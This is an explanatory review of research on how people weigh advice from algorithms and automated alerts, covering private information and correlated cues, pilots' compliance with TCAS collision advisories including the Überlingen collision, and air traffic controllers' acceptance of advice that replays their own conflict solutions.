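One of the clearest reasons to override advice is having a relevant cue that the advisor lacks. Suppose a patient takes a beta-blocker, but the program has no record of the drug and treats the patient's slow pulse as a sign that there is no infection. The doctor knows that the drug explains the pulse, so the program's answer should count for little. If instead the program has a cue that the doctor lacks, such as a blood test result, the doctor's failure to find any sign of infection is only a weak reason to reject the program's diagnosis of one.

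People who have such private information often use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, published in *Management Science*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They averaged their own forecast with the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. This mistake, called naive advice weighting in the paper, increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

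Consider a shop where the algorithm correctly predicts sales of 100 umbrellas in an ordinary week. The manager, who is worse at reading past sales, would guess 120. In a festival week, the manager, unlike the algorithm, also knows that the festival will add 40 sales, and guesses 160. Averaging the two forecasts gives 110 in the ordinary week, when the right answer is 100, and 130 in the festival week, when it is 140. A manager who averages therefore departs from the algorithm too much in the ordinary week and too little in the festival week. It would be better to start from the algorithm's 100 and add 40 for the festival.

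That approach requires the manager to know that the algorithm has not already accounted for the festival. In a second experiment, telling participants which cues the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those cues. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced their error by 34%.

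A designer can also choose an AI for what it adds to the operator's information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure of how much useful information an AI's prediction contains beyond what the person's decisions already reflect. AI models that scored higher on it improved people's decisions more. However, the designer may not know what private information users have. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that select some of a case's features for a person to consider. It proves that the best policy for a user with no private information is also the safest when the designer can't tell what users know. This result requires users to draw the correct inferences from what they see, and it fails if they update naively.

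### When operators misjudge the overlap

Agreement can be strong evidence when a condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the AI read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the two flags for independent evidence could start treatment that isn't justified.

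There is evidence that people neglect overlap. In *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) varied how strongly the advisors' cues were correlated. Participants were more confident when their advisors agreed, but the correlation between the cues did not affect their confidence. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reported similar neglect among radiologists, who also gave the AI too little weight.

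Amin and colleagues calculated when this neglect does more harm than the advice does good. The answer depends on the share of the AI's cues that the operator already has, and on the AI's precision, meaning how closely its estimates cluster around the truth. If the share is below half, even an imprecise AI improves the operator's estimates, but if it is above half, an imprecise AI makes them worse.

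In the model's main example, the operator's own evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand. If two-thirds of the AI's cues are familiar to the operator, the AI starts to help once it is about two-thirds as precise as the operator. Once it is about 11% more precise than the operator, it does better alone than the operator does with its help. If more than three-quarters of the AI's cues are familiar, the assisted operator never does better than both the unaided operator and the AI alone. Seeing the AI's advice would never hurt an operator who correctly allowed for the overlap, so all the harm in this model comes from misusing the advice.

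Allowing for the overlap correctly is harder when the AI is new. Byun and Wilder consider a scientist who can easily collect an AI's forecasts and compare them with their own, but rarely learns which forecasts came true. They ask when the scientist can use the AI without doing worse, at any plausible level of AI quality. A safe rule exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the scientist's. The scientist finds the part of the AI's forecast that their own doesn't predict, and adjusts their forecast by a small, fixed fraction of that part.

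The guarantee is harder to obtain when the two errors are positively correlated. It requires the covariance of the errors to be smaller than the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the variation in the scientist's forecasts that is noise. If a quarter of that variation is noise, the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth must be more than four times the covariance of the errors. The condition is harder to meet with a better scientist, because less of the variation in their forecasts is noise.

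Byun and Wilder also tried to make a language model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Telling it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on the forecasting questions and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the social science experiments. No other instruction produced a negative correlation on either set. The best combined forecasts of the experiments had only about 6% less squared error than people's forecasts after statistical correction.

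Another option is to divide the cases between people and the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Showing people those predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

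### The case for similarity

An advisor whose errors differ from the operator's can improve the operator's decisions more, but can also make them worse. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested how people respond to aids whose errors are or aren't human-like, and they point out that similar errors give a better worst case. A person who accepted all the wrong advice and rejected all the right advice would be right only when both parties were initially right. In the infection example, this happens for 64% of patients if the errors are independent, 72% in the middle row and 80% if the errors are identical.

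The better advisor therefore depends on how well the operator resolves disagreements. Less overlap gives higher accuracy if the doctor picks the right side more than half the time, but more overlap is safer if the doctor is usually wrong in disagreements, perhaps because the program's wrong answers come with persuasive explanations.

Similarity might also help the doctor resolve disagreements correctly, because operators can check only reasoning they can follow. Suppose the doctor can't follow an independent program's reasoning and resolves 60% of disagreements correctly, for an overall accuracy of 83%. With the more similar program in the middle row, the doctor can see where the reasoning goes wrong and resolves 80% correctly, for an overall accuracy of 85%. But if the doctor learned to resolve 75% of disagreements with the independent program, accuracy would reach 88%, the maximum possible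 with the similar program.

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical research in which teams outperformed both people and AI alone when clinicians had learned to question the AI's output and the system gave evidence for it. But a doctor can follow an AI's reasoning without sharing it. For example, a doctor who relies on temperature can still understand why a program gives more weight to a blood test, and can check whether the laboratory mixed up the samples.

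Predictable errors are also easier to plan for. A hospital that knows which fractures its doctors tend to miss can send those X-rays to a second reader, and the same precaution covers a program that misses the same fractures. A program that failed on X-rays every doctor found easy would need new checks, and at first nobody would know which X-rays needed them. Here too, knowing how the advisor works can give the same benefit as similarity. A pilot who knows that a collision alert divides distance by closing speed can predict that it won't warn of a slow intruder 1,300 feet away, even though the pilot would never judge the danger that way.

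## Do pilots follow collision alerts that use criteria unlike their own?

Airline pilots often depart from a collision alert's commands, even when they want the alert in the cockpit. Pritchett and Hansman found this in a flight simulator study that preceded their study of pilots' unaided reactions to an aircraft straying from a parallel approach. Eighteen airline pilots, who averaged 15,200 hours of flying, each flew 36 approaches to one of two parallel runways 4,300 feet apart. On every approach, an aircraft approaching the other runway strayed towards them. On two-thirds of the approaches, a modified version of TCAS sounded an alert and commanded a climb or a descent. On the rest, the pilots had only a traffic display and decided for themselves how to avoid the other aircraft.

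Pilots counted as conforming if they reacted within five seconds and then climbed or descended at least as sharply as the TCAS calculation assumes. They failed to conform on about 40% of the approaches with commands. Slow reactions explain only part of this, because 66% of reactions came within five seconds and only 61% of those matched the command.

On approaches where no command appeared, about 25% of pilots' manoeuvres still matched what TCAS would have commanded. Seeing the command raised that share to 60%, so its effect was smaller than the 60% alone suggests.

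The two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other on 4% of approaches. These near misses were less common when pilots followed the command, but the difference was statistically clear only between pilots who saw and followed the command and pilots who saw no command and did something else. Pilots also chose whether to conform, so harder encounters may have caused both the non-conformance and the near misses. Seeing the command seemed to help even pilots who didn't follow it exactly, since they came within 1,000 feet of the intruder less often than pilots who saw none.

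The pilots preferred the procedures with TCAS commands to the one without by a factor of four, so they did not dislike the system. TCAS issues only climb and descent commands, and the pilots who did not follow them turned more often, perhaps because they thought a turn made the climb or descent unnecessary.

The traffic display also affected how often pilots followed commands. Some versions marked the path that the other aircraft was supposed to follow, and 17 of the 18 pilots said this was useful. Yet pilots followed commands less often with the improved displays than with the standard one, and had more near misses. Some commented that the marking freed them from watching how fast the intruder was converging. Pritchett and Hansman suspected that it encouraged pilots to judge danger by sideways drift instead of time to collision. That fits the results, but a clearer picture of the traffic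 may also make pilots more confident about overriding a command.

### Two criteria for the same intruder

The study without alerts had 19 participants, 11 of them students who had never flown. The researchers added the intruder's heading to some displays and its predicted path to others, to see whether participants would use closing speed if it were easier to see. Participants still relied on sideways distance. Relying on it works well enough against a slow intruder, but on the fastest collision course, 95% of reactions came too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to prevent a near miss.

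Pritchett and Hansman then compared two criteria for an automatic alert. One was the Non-Transgression Zone (NTZ), a fixed strip between the two approach paths, with the alert sounding when an aircraft enters it. Controllers who monitor parallel runways by radar already used a similar zone. The researchers set the NTZ alert to sound at a sideways distance of 1,350 feet, the average at which people had reacted unaided, so its criterion was close to the operators' own.

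The other criterion, which Carpenter and Kuchar developed at MIT, puts a boundary around the pilot's aircraft. An intruder on the boundary has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a collision even if the pilot immediately climbs and turns away. Simulations of many possible intruder paths determine where the boundary lies. The boundary depends on the intruder's speed, heading and bank, so its shape on a display changes every second and is much harder to picture than a fixed strip.

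The table shows when each alert sounds in the four encounters that the researchers used to compare them, with runways 2,000 feet apart.

| Intruder | NTZ alert | MIT alert |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, on a collision course | At 1,350 feet, 22 seconds before collision | At 960 feet, 17 seconds before collision |
| Fast, on a collision course | At 1,350 feet, 9 seconds before collision | At 1,780 feet, 12 seconds before collision |
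| Slow, passing more than 1,000 feet away | Always, unnecessarily | Unnecessarily in about 46% of runs |
| Fast, passing 500 to 600 feet away | Always, unnecessarily | Unnecessarily in almost every run |

The MIT alert gives three more seconds against the fast intruder, when there is least time to react, and raises fewer unnecessary alarms about slow ones. To someone judging by distance, however, it seems to come too early in the fast encounter and too late in the slow one. Pilots are less likely to disagree with the manoeuvre than with a TCAS command, because the MIT logic assumes a climbing turn away from the intruder, which was the most popular choice in the unaided study. That let the researchers concentrate on disagreements about when to act.

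### Consonance and dissonance

A display can show the boundary that triggers the alert (consonance) or a different one (dissonance). Consonance differs from cue agreement because an operator may look at the MIT boundary on the screen and still rely on distance.

Pritchett and Hansman tested both conditions with 12 people, none of them airline crew. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three were students with none. Each completed 36 runs, which combined three displays (plain, NTZ boundary, MIT boundary) with three alert conditions (none, NTZ, MIT) and the four encounters in the table. Participants kept the wings level in simulated turbulence and, when the neighbouring aircraft strayed, pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether they thought they needed to manoeuvre. The researchers asked them to use their best judgment and did not require them to obey the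 alerts.

Without alerts, people reacted closer to when the displayed criterion would have triggered. With MIT alerts, they reacted soonest after the alert when the display showed the MIT boundary, and furthest in time from the alert when the display showed the NTZ boundary. This is the pattern to expect if consonance helps, but the reactions varied too much for the difference to be statistically reliable.

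The reliable results support consonance less clearly. People reacted closer to NTZ alerts when the display showed either boundary than when it showed none, so even a mismatched boundary helped. Late reactions to the fast intruder were also less common when the display showed the MIT boundary, but this difference was significant only with NTZ alerts, a dissonant condition. Showing people a better criterion may have helped them whether or not it matched the alert.

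People were less certain of their decisions after an MIT alert than with no alert. They also rated MIT alerts as early more often than NTZ alerts, although this difference could be due to chance. Apparently, an alert that sounds before the operator sees danger can seem premature even when it leaves barely enough time to escape.

Pritchett's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* summarizes a larger follow-up study in which 45 people each completed 45 runs. The design again crossed three displays with three alert conditions, but each person used only one display, to reduce learning between displays. On average, people reacted about five seconds after an alert. Among the consonant and dissonant combinations, reactions were closest to the MIT criterion when both the display and the alert used it, and furthest from it when an MIT alert was paired with an NTZ display. This time the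 effects were statistically significant.

Pritchett points out that this is hard to interpret because people usually reacted after both criteria had triggered, so any earlier reaction was also closer to both triggers. For the fast intruder, the MIT criterion triggers 12 seconds before collision and the NTZ criterion 9 seconds before. Someone who normally reacts with 7 seconds left, and now reacts with 8, has moved closer to both. They may have adopted the MIT criterion, or the display may just have made them quicker. They are safer either way, but only adopting the criterion would mean that the display had changed how they weighed the cues.

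The slow intruder is a better test because the MIT criterion triggers later than people normally react to it, so anyone who adopted the criterion would wait longer. In the 12-person study, people reacted to the slow intruder at 1,240 feet on average with the plain display and at 1,210 feet with the MIT boundary. The MIT criterion triggers at 960 feet, so their reactions shifted only about a tenth of the way towards it.

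The comparison between the two consonant conditions, where the display and alert used the same criterion, is the closest these experiments come to testing cue agreement. In the 45-person study, reactions were much closer to the alert when both used the NTZ criterion than when both used the MIT criterion. But people would have reacted near the NTZ criterion anyway, since the researchers had based it on unaided reactions. The unfamiliar MIT alerts changed behaviour more, because they brought reactions closer to their criterion and the NTZ alerts did not, although reactions still ended up further from the MIT alerts.

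In the 12-person study, half of the encounters needed no manoeuvre, so the researchers could also check whether the displays helped people tell real collision courses from harmless ones. Participants correctly detected slightly more real collision courses when the display showed the MIT boundary, but the difference could be due to chance. Late reactions and false alarms remained common with every display.

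### What pilots know that the alert does not use

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, argue that pilots override an alert when they feel a need to check its command and the check gives a different answer. Pilots may check because they fear the system will miss a danger or raise a false alarm, or because they trust their own judgment more. They may also have information that the system lacks.

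Visual contact is the main example, since a pilot who can see the other aircraft may judge that it will pass safely. A pilot may also hear a controller on the radio clear the other aircraft to a different altitude, which TCAS doesn't take into account because it calculates only from the aircraft's movements. In a survey that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots gave both as reasons for ignoring TCAS commands or switching them off. Like the shop manager's knowledge of the festival, such information can be a good reason to override the advice.

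False alarms also reduce confidence. One analysis estimated that TCAS would give false alarms on 10% of normal approaches to parallel runways 1,800 feet apart. Real collision courses are so rare that a pilot may see many false alarms but never a correct alert, which leaves little chance to learn that the system works.

An alert may also use information that the pilot lacks. When two aircraft with TCAS approach each other, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend. A pilot who looks out of the window can see where the other aircraft is but not what its crew is about to do.

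*TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes a November 2011 case in which a Finnair Boeing 757 continued to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. Its crew reported keeping the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and their TCAS had to reverse its command to a climb. The Finnair crew had real evidence from seeing the traffic, but their decision to keep descending made the other crew's correct response unsafe.

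### Compliance in service

The first large survey of pilots who used TCAS, published in 1993, found that they had deliberately not followed 24.7% of the manoeuvres it commanded. More recent figures depend heavily on the source and counting method. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, surveyed 3,800 pilots about the five years to 2017, and their answers suggested that crews did not follow about 11% of resolution advisories (the official term for TCAS commands).

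*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could score 1,032 of them. By the strictest method, crews were correctly following 38% after eight seconds. Of the advisories that lasted at least twelve seconds, crews were correctly following 55% at twelve seconds.

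Eight seconds is hardly enough for some manoeuvres. For example, a crew in level flight that takes five seconds to react and then pushes the nose down at the standard rate will not quite have reached the required descent by then. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised another method that allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. Using it, they found 55% compliance after eight seconds and 54% after twelve.

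This method also identified weak responses, in which the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly. They made up another 31% of cases at eight seconds and 28% at twelve. In the remaining 14% to 18%, crews did nothing, moved the wrong way or overdid the manoeuvre. Those shares are much closer to the survey's 11%, although the two studies did not count quite the same things. Much of the gap between pilots' reports and radar data may therefore come from weak responses that the pilots considered compliance.

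Compliance measured in simulators also depends on how it is scored. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in only 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. A training programme improved compliance in that study, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

Compliance in the radar data also differed by type of command. After twelve seconds, by the strict method, crews were correctly following only 21% of commands to climb and 31% of commands to descend. For commands to level off, the figures were 68% when the aircraft had been descending and 58% when it had been climbing. TCAS often issues these commands when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned altitude and another is flying at the next level. In those cases the crew was about to level off anyway,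 so some of the apparent compliance is probably just output agreement.

In the 2017 survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. This accounted for 45% of the advisories they said they had not followed. Another 15% ended before the crew could respond, and 11% came too close to the ground. Under international rules, seeing the other aircraft is not a valid reason to ignore an advisory. By the survey's count, pilots might have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases, for example because following the advisory would have endangered the aircraft.

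Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance with climb commands was no better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and crews are less likely to see each other. After eight seconds, crews were correctly following 4 of 28 climb commands above 29,000 feet and 11 of 61 below 10,000 feet. If visual contact explained most of the failures, compliance should have been better at high altitude, but these numbers are small. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the crews' reasons, and radar data can't show them, so it is unknown whether some crews failed to comply partly because their own criteria clashed with the alert's.

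Crews who correctly followed their advisories passed the other aircraft with more vertical distance than crews who did not, though too few cases involved a serious loss of separation to estimate the effect on collisions. Londner and Moss add in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the chance of a pilot responding varies with the encounter. A safety simulation that gives every encounter the same chance can therefore underestimate the risk where pilots are least likely to respond.

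Manufacturers have tried to reduce the causes of disagreement between pilots and alerts. One Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. Another helps crews fly the commanded manoeuvre using the autopilot or the flight director, which shows guidance on the pilot's main display.

### When two advisors conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend, and continued after the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction.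 The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan could have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan required the Boeing to stay level, and the TCAS plan required the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew could not tell from the traffic display which plan the other crew was following, so comparing the advice with their own reading of the distance or closing speed would not have shown them which advice to follow. They needed a rule about which advisor took precedence, but the German accident investigators found the existing regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory.

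Pilots must now explicitly follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, a rule that IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* restates. Crews still sometimes break it. In June 2011, over Switzerland, the crew of a small Hahn Air jet followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb. The jet passed a German Wings airliner 50 feet away vertically and 0.6 nautical miles away horizontally, and neither crew saw the other. The investigators could not explain why two experienced pilots had done this.

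The consequences can also reach aircraft outside the original conflict. *ACAS bulletin 1* describes a Boeing 737 that followed a controller's instruction to descend when its TCAS had commanded a climb. The other aircraft, an ATR 72, was correctly descending, and its TCAS had to command a steeper descent, which brought it into conflict with a third aircraft below.

These cases provide little evidence about cue agreement because the crews had to choose between two sources of authority, and nobody measured how they weighed the traffic. But a coordinated manoeuvre protects both aircraft only if each crew can count on the other to comply, so the cases do show why a designer might want pilots to comply even when they have good evidence of their own.

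### False alerts and understandable ones

An unnecessary alert may or may not have a cause the operator can see. Suppose a car's collision warning sounds because the vehicle ahead brakes, and that vehicle then turns off the road. The driver didn't need the warning but can see what caused it. If the warning sounds on an empty road, the driver can find no reason for it. A designer who counts only whether a collision was coming will score both warnings as false alarms.

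Cue agreement should affect how many unnecessary alerts fall into each group, because operators can more easily see what triggered an alert when it uses the cues they watch.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, used a driving simulator to compare alarms that had no apparent cause with alarms that were unnecessary but fitted the traffic situation. The first kind reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings. The second did not, and tended to support both. Because the experimenters controlled the alarms, the study can show that being able to connect an alarm to something on the road affects drivers' trust and compliance. It did not measure how drivers weighed distance or speed, so it can't show whether warnings that weigh these cues as the driver does would work better than warnings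 that are merely easy to understand.

Air traffic controllers also get alerts when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed 495 of these alerts from real operations in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009) and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not ignore true alerts more often or respond to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. False alerts may have done so little harm because an alert about two aircraft that will pass just outside the minimum legal separation looks reasonable on a radar screen.

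Controllers responded to alerts less often when the geometry of the conflict was hard to visualize, and they were also less likely to act before those alerts sounded. Alerts could help most in these conflicts, but controllers would also find them hardest to check. Because the study was observational, and conflicts that are hard to visualize may differ in other ways, such as urgency, it can show where controllers' actions diverge from alerts in real work, but not that a difference in cues is the reason.

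Many experiments vary only how often an alert is wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for traffic conflicts while doing a flight-like tracking task. In the first experiment, the basic version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the second, a lower threshold changed this to 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the alert that raised more false alarms, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. The experiments did not vary whether pilots could see why a false alarm had sounded.

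The parallel-approach experiments can't fill this gap, because the neighbouring aircraft strayed in every encounter with an alert, so even the unnecessary alerts had a visible cause. To isolate the effect of cues, an experimenter would need two alerting systems with the same number of misses and false alarms, one using sideways distance and the other using closing speed, and would have to record each pilot's own reactions beforehand. Some of the false alarms would also have to come from faults unrelated to the traffic. The experimenter could then test whether pilots forgive errors that fit their own way of judging, and whether they still notice the system's errors when their own judgment is wrong for the same reason.

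## Do air traffic controllers accept advice that copies their own solutions?

Air traffic controllers try to resolve conflicts between aircraft minutes before a pilot would get a collision alert, and they usually have several good ways to do it. If two aircraft at the same altitude are on crossing paths, a controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Software that looks for the shortest route may choose differently from a controller who wants a solution that needs little further monitoring. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) argues that this mismatch partly explains why controllers have been reluctant to accept such software. The title refers to the match between a machine's proposed solution and the way the operator would solve the problem.

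Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts as controllers do, but they could not guarantee that its solutions would match any particular controller's. Researchers in MUFASA, a European project, avoided this problem by recording how each controller solved a conflict and later replaying the solution to the same controller as the machine's advice, so they needed no conflict-solving software.

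### The replay experiment

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part. Most worked on en-route traffic, including three trainees near the end of their training. In the first week they handled short simulated traffic scenes, each with one planned conflict hidden among other aircraft. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the controllers' solutions into advice. In the fourth week the controllers faced the same conflicts again, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the traffic pattern and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left the area.

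The advice appeared on the display as a new heading, a new speed or both, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution (conformal advice), and the other half replayed a colleague's workable solution that moved the other aircraft or used a different manoeuvre (nonconformal advice). Controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognized their own solutions.

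The table gives the results by type of advice and by how busy the traffic was. Agreement is the controllers' rating of the advice, in standard deviations above or below the average.

| | Accepted | Agreement | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 75.0% | +0.23 | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | −0.23 | 5.9 seconds |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | +0.16 | 5.1 seconds |
| Quiet traffic | 57.0% | −0.16 | 5.7 seconds |

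Controllers accepted advice that copied their own solutions more often than advice that copied a colleague's. They also gave it higher agreement ratings and responded to it faster, and all three differences were statistically significant. But busy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as copying the controller's own solution did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. The agreement ratings fit this explanation, since the gap between own and colleagues' solutions was 0.61 standard deviations in quiet traffic and only 0.33 in busy traffic, although the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

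Controllers may have preferred their own solutions partly because those solutions were better. Both kinds of advice came from controllers and so should have been similar in quality, but Westin notes that the geometry of each conflict favoured some solutions. If 12 of the 16 controllers found the best solution to a conflict, their own solution would be better than the colleague's for those 12, and the reverse would be true for only four.

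### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers turned down 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They may have been inconsistent, so that by the fourth week they would not have chosen what they did in the first. They may also have distrusted the machine, or the display may not have shown them why the advice made sense. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine still in training.

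All 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenes in between. How consistent they looked depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. But whichever aircraft they moved, seven consistently sent it behind the other one and four consistently sent it in front. These 11 included all the experienced controllers.

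A controller can therefore have a stable plan, such as "send the one I move behind the other", but move different aircraft on different days. A replay copies the details along with the plan, so it can clash with what the controller would do now. This is close to what Dhami and Olsson call false disagreement, in which judges share a policy but give different answers, except that here both judges are the same person. Westin and colleagues concluded that such variability could explain the rejections in the first experiment, but they did not test this directly.

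The evidence on distrust of machines is weaker. The researchers attributed the advice to another controller in one run and to automation in the other. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so neither the source nor conformance could have made much difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own solutions, although the solutions were identical. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it is another sign that an advisor's perceived similarity can differ from its actual similarity.

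Two participants in this part of the study also agreed that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant commented that there had been no reason to distrust it. Acceptance may therefore be a poor measure of what a controller thinks of the advice, at least in a simulator where nothing has gone wrong yet.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display, one of which showed more about how the other aircraft limited the available headings and speeds. They found advice easier to understand with the fuller version but accepted it no more often. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones (66.7%). This difference is in the same direction as in the Shannon experiment, but it amounts to two pieces of advice and was not statistically significant.

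### Advice from trained models

An advisor can replay a controller's own solution only for a conflict that the controller has already solved. In daily use, a personalised advisor would have to predict how the controller would solve a new conflict. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) reported that machine learning could identify an operator's strategy from demonstrations and apply it to similar conflicts, but left open whether this would increase acceptance.

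A second European project, MAHALO, studied that question. Before its main trials, *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) predicted that controllers would accept conformal advice more readily than optimised advice and trust it more. The trials involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) analysed usable data from 32 of them.

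Each controller first solved 36 conflicts (six scenes, each repeated six times). Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice on two of those conflicts. The personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, and the group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimal advice was designed to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of their preferences. The display showed the new heading alone, with a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, or with both the diagram and a written explanation. Controllers could accept or alter the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

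The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so they based the personal advice on consistent patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. The results differed between countries and between conflicts. The last column shows how much controllers changed the distance that the advice would have left between the two aircraft.

| Trial | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Average change to the distance, in nautical miles |
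|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimal 0.54 |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | No clear difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimal | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimal 2.02 |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | Largest for optimal |

Controllers clearly agreed more with personal advice than with optimal advice only in the last of these trials, and in the first they did the opposite. The first result may not count against conformance, because the personal advice apparently had not captured the Italian controllers' preferences. They tended to rate the optimal advice as closer to what they would have done. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart they kept the two, so the researchers could infer little about their preferences from six attempts at each conflict.

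Controllers thus seem to have preferred the advice that looked most like their own solutions. But they rated similarity after responding to the advice, so some may have called a solution similar because they liked it.

Separation distance mattered most. En-route controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart, and each controller habitually adds a margin. The optimal advice aimed for about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers whose usual separation was close to the target generally responded better to the advice. In the second Italian trial, which included the written explanation, the half whose usual separation was closer to the target typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

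The explanation included the target distance, which made any mismatch easier to see. This may be why more information did not make controllers accept advice more often overall, and sometimes seemed to make them accept it less.

### Later trials

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviewed 16 papers published up to the end of 2024, describes a 2024 trial by Guleria, Pham and Alam. The trial compared advice close to a controller's usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between the two. Controllers liked advice close to their usual behaviour best, the compromise almost as much, and the time-saving advice less. If that result holds up, designers may be able to use a compromise to gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance.

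In another study that the survey covers, Guleria and colleagues compared just two controllers. One had a very consistent style and accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions, judging them more efficient. Conformance may therefore matter mainly to people with settled habits, which would make personalised advice most attractive to the controllers who least need help. Two people are too few to establish this, and the experienced Swedish controllers who accepted nearly everything don't fit the pattern.

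*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) still treats unfamiliar solutions as an obstacle. It observes that optimised routes can satisfy every mathematical constraint and still look erratic to controllers, who expect tidy headings and standard flows. Such routes are also harder to put into the standard phrases that controllers use on the radio. A controller who rejects an unfamiliar solution may therefore have practical reasons and isn't necessarily showing prejudice.

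### Accepting workable advice

These experiments varied output agreement. A controller sees only the solution, such as "turn this aircraft right", and Westin points out that nobody can tell for certain from a solution how the advisor reached it.

The replays come closer to cue agreement than most advice does, because the controller's own policy produced them. But the researchers compared them with colleagues' solutions without measuring which cues those colleagues had used. Some colleagues may have weighed everything as the controller did but chosen differently between two equally good options. Separating agreement on cues from agreement on solutions would require some advice that gives the controller's usual solution for unfamiliar reasons, and some that gives an unfamiliar solution for the usual reasons.

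Acceptance rates also overstate how much the advice changed controllers' decisions, because controllers in the replay experiment did not commit to a solution before seeing the advice. Their colleagues' solutions are closer to opposing advice, and controllers accepted more than half of those.

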